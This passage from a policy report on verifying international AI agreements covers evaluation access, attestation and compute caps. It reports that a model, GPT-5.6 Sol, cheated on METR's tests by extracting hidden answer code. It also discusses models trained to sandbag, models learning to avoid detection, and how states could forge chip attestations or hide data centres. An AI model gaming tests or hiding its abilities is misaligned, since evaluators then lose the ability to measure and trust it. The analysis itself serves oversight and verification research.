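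A model can also spoil a measurement by finding a shortcut. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On this suite, METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

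METR's standard practice of scoring cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting cheating as success put the estimate above 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

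The highest value, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. At 11.3 hours the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. More attempts wouldn't resolve the disagreement, which is about how to score attempts in which the model cheats. Scoring a cheat as a failure means assuming the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model with an ability it never showed.

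METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In a treaty inspection, such scores would come from the party under suspicion.

### Three kinds of deceiver

In the game, in o3's training and in METR's tests, the evaluators had a model to examine. The model, a developer or a state could deceive a treaty verifier, and only some of their deceptions leave traces in the model being tested.

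If a model is deceiving its testers but its developer is honest, elicitation and white-box tools are the right response, because the developer also wants to know what the model can do and can supply the weights, permit further training and show the chain of thought. Even this access doesn't guarantee a correct result. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional pre-deployment tests can't settle whether it had, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

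A dishonest developer could train the model it submits to underperform in tests. The auditing game came closest to this case, and Taylor and colleagues compare their set-up to "a malicious developer seeking to fool evaluators". The hidden ability is still in the weights, so an evaluator who has the weights has a fair chance of uncovering it. An evaluator who can only send questions to the developer's servers is limited to the methods that failed worst in the game. The AI Security Institute says the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

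The developer could instead submit a version that really is weaker, such as an earlier checkpoint. Elicitation can't recover an ability the weaker model doesn't have, and a perfect white-box tool would correctly find no deception. The verifier would need proof that the tested model is the one in use.

A developer can also influence what evaluators publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

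Elicitation and white-box tools cannot help if a state never submits the model. Finding it would require evidence of hidden training, perhaps from electricity use.

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators could catch 90% of models trained to hold back, and that a third of cheating states trained a model to hold back, a third submitted a weaker version and a third hid the model altogether. With no other checks, inspectors would catch 30% of the cheating states. In the earlier example, a clean inspection added little assurance at that rate. In practice the rate would probably be lower, because a state that knew the inspectors' methods would avoid the one kind of cheating they could catch.

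### Whether the practice prepares staff for deceptive states

A defender of the institutes could reply that their staff already work on detecting deception. They distrust clean results and look for innocent explanations of odd ones, and some have played the deceiver themselves. On this view, detecting deception by a state is the same kind of problem, but with a cleverer deceiver.

The reply is strongest on how to run an inspectorate. In the auditing game, people had to state their level of suspicion as a number before they knew the answer, and some cases were innocent and others guilty. Inspectors could rehearse the same way, with one team playing the inspected state and some exercises containing no breach. The false accusation of Yew would be a good teaching case, as would METR's decision to publish all three values when its usual rule would have produced a single respectable number.

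The practice carries over less well to the inspection itself. The blue team could rerun the same model as often as its hours allowed, under conditions it controlled, and at the end the referee told it where it had gone wrong. Inspectors may wait years to learn whether a state deceived them, or never find out, so they would have far fewer chances to correct their methods. A state can also delay a visit, move equipment or expel the inspectors, none of which Cedar could do. In the game, the blue team lost only a point for a false accusation. The game also gave no practice in deciding where to look, because the red team handed over all five models at the start.

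## Britain's loss of early access in 2026 and the access verification needs

AISI can test only the models that developers give it. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without giving it to AISI first, and the press then learned that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. The White House dropped the request in October. AISI had no legal means of resisting the request, and a treaty verifier with no stronger legal rights could lose its access just as easily.

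### How AISI lost and regained early access

AISI's position had looked strong in April. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had also received Fable, another Anthropic model, before its release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

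The same month, the US government put temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after discovering a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety mechanisms. The restrictions barred foreigners from using the two models. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani summary of Financial Times reporting.

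Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to approved American organisations. It left Britain's AISI out of the pre-release evaluation of one of its models for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that the company had declined to submit the model. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by NDTV Profit. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for AISI to be left out, but had no confirmation at that point.

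On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a US review of their models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treated these launches as a second round of withholding early access from Britain, although neither company confirmed it.

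The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It is not publicly known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

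Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The request must have been made before the first report, and the reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. The difference could matter to a verifier because the 29-day training run worked out in the first section would fit inside a 40-day gap in access but not a 17-day one.

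The best public sign that access has held came on 1 December, when AISI published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both completed "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest practice network so far. According to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so OpenAI was still giving it more access than an ordinary customer gets.

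### The reasons each government gave

A senior US official explained the decision to Politico by saying that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless the American review of Astra had already finished.

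The concern has some basis. A model that can take over a computer network is a threat to American networks whoever is running it, and outside testers may get a version with its safeguards switched off. A few weeks' head start would let US agencies look for flaws the model could exploit. But Washington could use the same argument to keep a model from any foreign tester for as long as it thinks American systems are vulnerable, and nobody has published a criterion for deciding when they no longer are.

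Britain argued that the risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss of early access. He told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 and that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models representing industry-wide jumps in capability, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

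The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan credited the recovery to weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations. The White House did not immediately explain its change of mind. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

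### The legal footing of access in three jurisdictions

Narayan told Parliament that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A Commons select committee has since listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

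In October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised the breadth of the clause and the short time Parliament had to examine it. On 17 November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI as having no legal power to compel access. Such a power would help against a reluctant company, but less so in a repeat of September, because an American developer under orders from Washington would have to disobey one of the two governments.

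Because of that dependence, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey have recommended that Britain negotiate access guarantees directly with other governments. Such guarantees would be closer to a treaty right than anything AISI has now.

The American institute, CAISI, also gets access to models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with its predecessor, giving it access to models before and after release, but these were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026, the Commerce Department renegotiated both memoranda and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

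A separate White House review is based on an executive order of 2 June, which asked officials to write a framework within 60 days. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before public release. The order makes the process voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. The White House has shown the framework only to participating companies, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The review reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026).

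Accounts differ on how voluntary participation is in practice. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of partners who receive their most sensitive models. It also reports that the White House said participation was voluntary.

The European Union can compel developers to give it access to their models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through an API (a connection for sending queries to a model) or through other technical means, including source code. A developer that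 refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These are the strongest powers any of the institutes can draw on, but the Act was written for companies selling into a market. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government breaking a treaty would have good reason to place its hidden work under that exemption.

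Companies have also voluntarily offered a kind of access. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. In a second essay in November, Amodei included independent evaluators among his principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Until a law requires this access, companies can presumably withdraw it.

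| Arrangement | Legal force | Timing | What the tester is known to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements with developers | Voluntary | Before and after release | The model, in some tests without its safeguards |
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | Voluntary | Before and after release | Models for evaluation and research |
| White House review framework | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | Closed models, on unpublished terms |
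| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | When the Commission opens an evaluation | Documents, and the model by API or other means, including source code |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | A continuing presence | Whatever the company and evaluators agree |

### Access as a scale

Two testers who both have "access" may see very different things. One may spend a week sending questions to a server, while the other spends a year on site reading training records and interviewing engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves.

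At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 is the highest level reached in current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. Companies that build the most advanced models should, in their view, aim to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company.

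AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A treaty verifier would want AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company they audit.

Several things have to increase together as an audit moves up the scale:

- **Duration.** An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring in between.
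- **System access.** This runs from a model's outputs to its internals, the training process and the allocation of compute within the company.
- **Documents.** Governance records can show what managers knew and decided, which no test of the model would reveal.
- **Staff interviews.** Engineers can contradict the documents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective in treaty verification too, and note that they have strong precedents.
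- **Resistance to deception.** Auditors take fewer of the company's statements as given, until at the top of the scale the result no longer depends on its honesty.

AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview fit best around AAL-1. The institute had access to the model before release and chose its own tasks, which is close to the best current practice. But the published account covers only one model's abilities, and AISI had to take Anthropic's word for which model it was testing.

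The institute may have deeper access that it doesn't discuss. Narayan was asked in January whether AISI had received particular companies' models before release, and replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public record doesn't show whether AISI routinely sees training logs or compute allocations, or whether it can interview a developer's staff in private. Outsiders can't place the White House review on the scale while its terms remain secret.

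On paper, the Commission's powers to demand documents and source code could support something like AAL-2. Embedded evaluators could go further because they stay on site, but only if the company lets them see the relevant files and publish what they find. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why permission to publish matters, since OpenAI had the right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information.

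Even an AAL-4 audit would cover only the audited company, so a verifier would also need a way to find undeclared sites, such as monitoring data centres from outside.

### A legal right of entry

Britain learned nothing about Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's decision to hold it back, because the company was free to refuse access and had ordinary reasons to do so. Under a treaty with a right of entry, a refusal is itself a breach, or at least strong evidence that something is wrong. Making refusals informative in this way is probably the largest benefit of a legal right.

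The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members such a right. Any member can request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state can't refuse it. The convention's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

Copying the timetable would be a mistake, though. The convention allows up to 108 hours between inspectors arriving in the country and entering the site. Cleaning a chemical plant in four and a half days is hard, and it may leave traces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Staff could send it out of the building over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in less than three minutes, then erase the original. An AI treaty would need either much faster entry or equipment already on site that kept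 its own records.

The right would also have to belong to an institution that both sides accept. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker in AI, and on 30 November he offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed for the role because neither AI superpower created it. September's events weaken that case. If AISI were proposed as an inspector of American companies, China could object that Washington had recently cut off and then restored AISI's access, and that AISI would have a strong incentive to avoid losing it again.

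### Proving which model the inspectors tested

If a state gives inspectors a model to test, they still have to establish that it is the one the state trained, or the one it has put into use. The British tests published in December include a harmless example of this problem. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the released model had tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

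For a capability limit, different weights would matter far more than tighter safeguards, because a state that controls a model can switch its safeguards off. But from the outside, a tester can't easily tell whether a developer has changed the safeguards, the weights or both.

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that an authentic evaluation must test the correct model, protect both sides' secrets, and measure what it is supposed to. For the first two requirements, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor that run only approved code and keep the data inside hidden, even from the machine's owner. Nvidia offers a version on its AI chips under the name Confidential Computing.

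An evaluation of this kind could work as follows:

1. Both sides read the evaluation program and approve it. The processor will refuse to run anything else.
2. The inspected state loads its model's weights in encrypted form, and the verifier loads its test tasks in the same way. Neither can read what the other has put in.
3. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short number that serves as their fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. With a standard 256-bit hash, the chance that two given models match by accident is about 1 in 10^77.
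4. The program runs the tasks and releases only the agreed result, together with the fingerprint. The processor signs both with a secret key stored in the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those from processors where the state trains or deploys its models. If they match, the weights are the same.

The evaluation's authenticity depends on the comparison in the last step, which is also the most demanding part. The state has to use trusted execution environments for its everyday work as well as for the test, or the verifier has nothing to compare. Honest operators also change their models' weights, for example by compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed copy would have a new fingerprint. An approved program could compress the model inside the sealed area and sign both fingerprints, but such a program would have to be written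 and agreed on for every legitimate kind of change.

A fingerprint doesn't show how much compute went into the weights, either. To link a model to a declared training run, a verifier might rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart describe this approach but consider it difficult because it needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak.

The main weakness is that the state owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory, unobserved. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state, and they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to resist one. If the state extracted a chip's secret key, it could write a program that imitated a trusted execution environment, reported the fingerprint of the declared model and returned any score the state liked. Inspectors could not tell the forged signature from a real one.

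A signature is also only as trustworthy as the company that put the key in the chip. Nvidia is American, so China would have to believe that the US government could not forge signatures from American data centres. A verifier could use chips from several manufacturers, or a separate security processor that both countries had designed and inspected, but that would mean developing more hardware before anyone could sign an agreement.

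Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. In this case, inspectors might run the evaluation on a machine that both sides had examined, in a room that both sides guarded. They could then visit the declared data centres and check the weights on randomly chosen servers. If 5% of the servers held a different model, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would fall to about 40%, and the inspectors would need to sample 299 servers to raise it to 95%.

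Those figures assume that inspectors can read the weights on a server without relying on the server's own report. One proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip that can save snapshots of the chip's memory, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Experts still disagree widely about this kind of hardware.

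None of this settles the third part of the problem, which is whether the test measures the right thing. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so tests may miss important properties of a model even when its identity is certain. A model trained to underperform still has a valid fingerprint, and in the auditing game the blue team's best method for exposing one was to train it further. The approved program could include a fixed amount of such training, but inspectors would need the inspected state's consent to try any new idea they had during the visit.

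### Espionage and managed access

A government can object that the deep access a verifier needs is indistinguishable from espionage. This objection is stronger for AI than for most weapons, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant can at most learn something useful. Notes on training methods could be nearly as valuable to a rival developer as the weights.

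September's dispute strengthens the objection. The White House was unwilling to let a close ally test American models before US agencies had finished. It would presumably be much less willing to open the same companies to a team that included Chinese officials, and Beijing would have similar doubts about admitting Americans. Inspectors also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test tasks.

Arms control has a method for this, called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of inspecting them all. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular listed chemicals are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. A state that gives less than full access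 must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way.

Most of these measures have plausible equivalents in AI. An evaluation could report only whether a model exceeds an agreed limit, without releasing the model's answers. Inspectors could read training records on site and leave with a statement that both sides had cleared. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents that no outsider may read. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. The British defence think tank RUSI uses a matrix to relate types of access to their risks (RUSI, 2026).

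Treaty inspectors are only partly comparable to financial auditors, because a company can sue an auditor who leaks, while a state has no court to turn to if an inspector's home government already has the weights. Non-disclosure agreements would therefore give the United States and China little protection from each other, and inspections would have to be designed to keep secrets from reaching the inspectors.

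Managed access also makes it somewhat harder for the verifier to detect cheating. A chemical inspector can work from a list of prohibited substances, and a yes or no for each may be enough, but capability testers often don't know in advance what they are looking for. A program that released only "below the limit" would also hide the transcripts they use to check a result. Managed access works better for a compute limit, because the inspector is checking whether a total exceeds a number, and the state can help with that without explaining what its models do.

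## Two draft treaties: limiting compute or limiting capability

Inspectors would need to see different things depending on what a treaty limits, as two designs published in 2025, neither of them in force, show. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have states ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute and gather their AI chips into monitored sites. The "conditional AI safety treaty" from the Existential Risk Observatory would require audits above a compute threshold and let AI safety institutes halt a project if the audits show unacceptable risks.

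### The thresholds

MIRI's draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines this as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so they set the limits low. No one may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing one further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need none. Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

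The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The draft would let people keep running those models. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so the draft limits how far anyone may modify them.

The draft also restricts where chips can be. Within 120 days, any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be at a site declared to the agreement's technical body. Owners keep their chips and can use them for permitted work, such as running old models. The 16-H100 cutoff fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

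*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes the conditional treaty, in which oversight begins at a compute threshold. Developers who cross it would have to pass audits of the model, their information security and their governance. The abstract gives no number, but the paper reviews the thresholds in other proposals for international agreements, which range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions used in the first section, one H100 would take 29 days to reach 10^21 FLOP, and 10,000 H100s would take the same time to reach 10^25. A treaty with the lowest threshold would therefore cover a hobbyist who ran one H100 for a month, while one with the highest would cover only large companies and governments.

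### What counts as a breach

Under MIRI's draft, a state promises not to exceed the limits or let anyone in its territory do so. It would also breach the agreement by leaving a large cluster off its register, moving chips without approval, or starting a mid-sized run without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Those inspectors would compare the training code with a list of approved techniques, and a new technique would be evidence of banned research.

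None of these breaches depends on what the model can do. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove intent or danger. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for using numbers to avoid arguments over wording. But the penalties range from extra monitoring and sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, which means a mistaken measurement could start a war.

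A state would presumably breach the conditional treaty by crossing the threshold without submitting to the audits, or by continuing after the institutes had ordered a pause. Training a model that turned out to be dangerous wouldn't be a breach in itself, since the institutes would decide afterwards whether the risk was acceptable. That leaves much more to judgement, and a state could follow every rule and still have foreign officials stop its most important project.

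A serious weakness of MIRI's draft is that the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of a suspected site on their own territory. They are the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council, and such an inspection needs the consent of both. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no such veto. Another version of MIRI's text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, a council of 15 states approves inspections by majority vote. This removes the veto, but the United States and China would have to accept that other states could outvote them on who may enter their data centres.

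The two versions also differ on what happens when the agency doesn't reply to an application. In the book's version, an application to train a mid-sized model counts as approved if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. Training runs could therefore be approved by default if the agency is understaffed. In the other version, understaffing would delay legal work.

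### Verifying a compute limit

Measuring the FLOP of one training run is a small part of checking a compute limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into subgoals. Three of them apply to any compute limit:

1. **Declared work is as stated.** The state says that a certain run produced a certain model, and the verifier confirms it.
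2. **Declared data centres do nothing else.** The verifier accounts for everything the known chips did.
3. **No undeclared data centres exist.** This includes large collections of chips spread over many small sites.

A low compute cap requires more accurate monitoring of known sites as well as a better search for hidden ones. A large data centre with ten thousand H100-class chips at 40% use performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, more than 100 times MIRI's ceiling. Inspectors who had accounted for 99% of that work could still have missed an illegal run in the remaining 1%. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, they could leave up to about 8% unexplained without missing an illegal run.

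A capability test doesn't directly establish any of the three. As with the tests of Mythos Preview, a score doesn't show how much compute went into training or whether another model exists elsewhere. It also can't show what the data centre did during the rest of the year, because training a second model on the same chips doesn't change the first model's weights.

Baker and colleagues' fourth subgoal is to confirm evaluation results or, more generally, that declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. Capability tests serve this subgoal, and the conditional treaty couldn't work without them. They also have some role in MIRI's draft, which lets its technical body test models from permitted runs to find out whether the thresholds need to change, and pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

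Verifiers would still have to meet the other three subgoals under a capability limit. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because verifiers have to identify which models, data and code a state used before testing them. A state trying to hide a dangerous model from testers would need chips to train it, and inspectors would have to look for those chips as they would under a compute cap.

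Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. States will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until much more research and development has been done. The human layers need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people a cheating state has to involve and how loyal those people are.

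### How better algorithms erode a cap

A FLOP limit is a proxy for a limit on capability, and it becomes a worse proxy each year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train is just dangerous enough for a treaty to forbid. With training efficiency improving threefold each year, matching that model after t years takes 10^25 / 3^t FLOP, or about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the two-year figure would be about 2.8 × 10^23. The sixfold rate is an assumption, included to show how much the result depends on the speed of progress. The number of chips needed to finish training in a given time falls at the same rate as the compute.

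| Years from now | Compute needed, 3× a year | Chips for a 29-day run | Compute needed, 6× a year | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 46 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 120 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 8 |

After two years at the slower rate, a state could train the forbidden model while staying almost within MIRI's ceiling. After four years at the faster rate, eight chips could train it in a month. The owner could keep that cluster at home, and the run would be too small to report. Chips will also improve in that time, so the run would need even less hardware.

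The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for an international AI agency, gives the agency that power. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues describe, one has states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and another suggests a review every couple of months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same amount of compute would do three times as much by the next annual review, but only about 20% more if reviews were two months apart.

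Frequent reviews wouldn't help much against a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. If a state made a discovery of that size and kept it secret, other countries wouldn't know that the cap had become too high.

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, also argues that progress in data and algorithms would continue if a treaty controlled only compute. The draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and has American and Chinese officials interview researchers and observe high-risk organisations from the inside. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading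 companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

Those numbers make the ban less hopeless than it sounds, but it is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. A better algorithm can start as one person's idea and take only a few pages of code. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. If so, inspecting chips would do little good.

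### Finding undeclared data centres

The other way to evade a cap is to hide the chips. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts at 700 watts each, and roughly 10 megawatts or somewhat more with cooling and other equipment. A site of that size can perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month at 40% use (see the first section). Scher and colleagues assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic and 50% use, which shortens the time to about 12 days.

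Detection from outside also starts to become unreliable near that size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how they rate each detection method by cluster size for international verification, and the deadlines they propose for registering clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity monitoring |
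|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some help, not reliable | Not rated useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying. Such a site could break MIRI's cap in 12 days, and neither satellites nor electricity data would reliably reveal it. It would draw about a megawatt, which a factory or a hospital might also use. These ratings are the judgement of people who favour the agreement, and nobody has tested them against a state trying to hide a data centre.

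A large site can be detected by its big footprint, its electrical substation and the a lot of waste heat it produces, and the power lines that supply it are visible even in public satellite images. A state could disguise the site as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which use comparable amounts of electricity, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors into those as well. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the digging could show up in satellite images.

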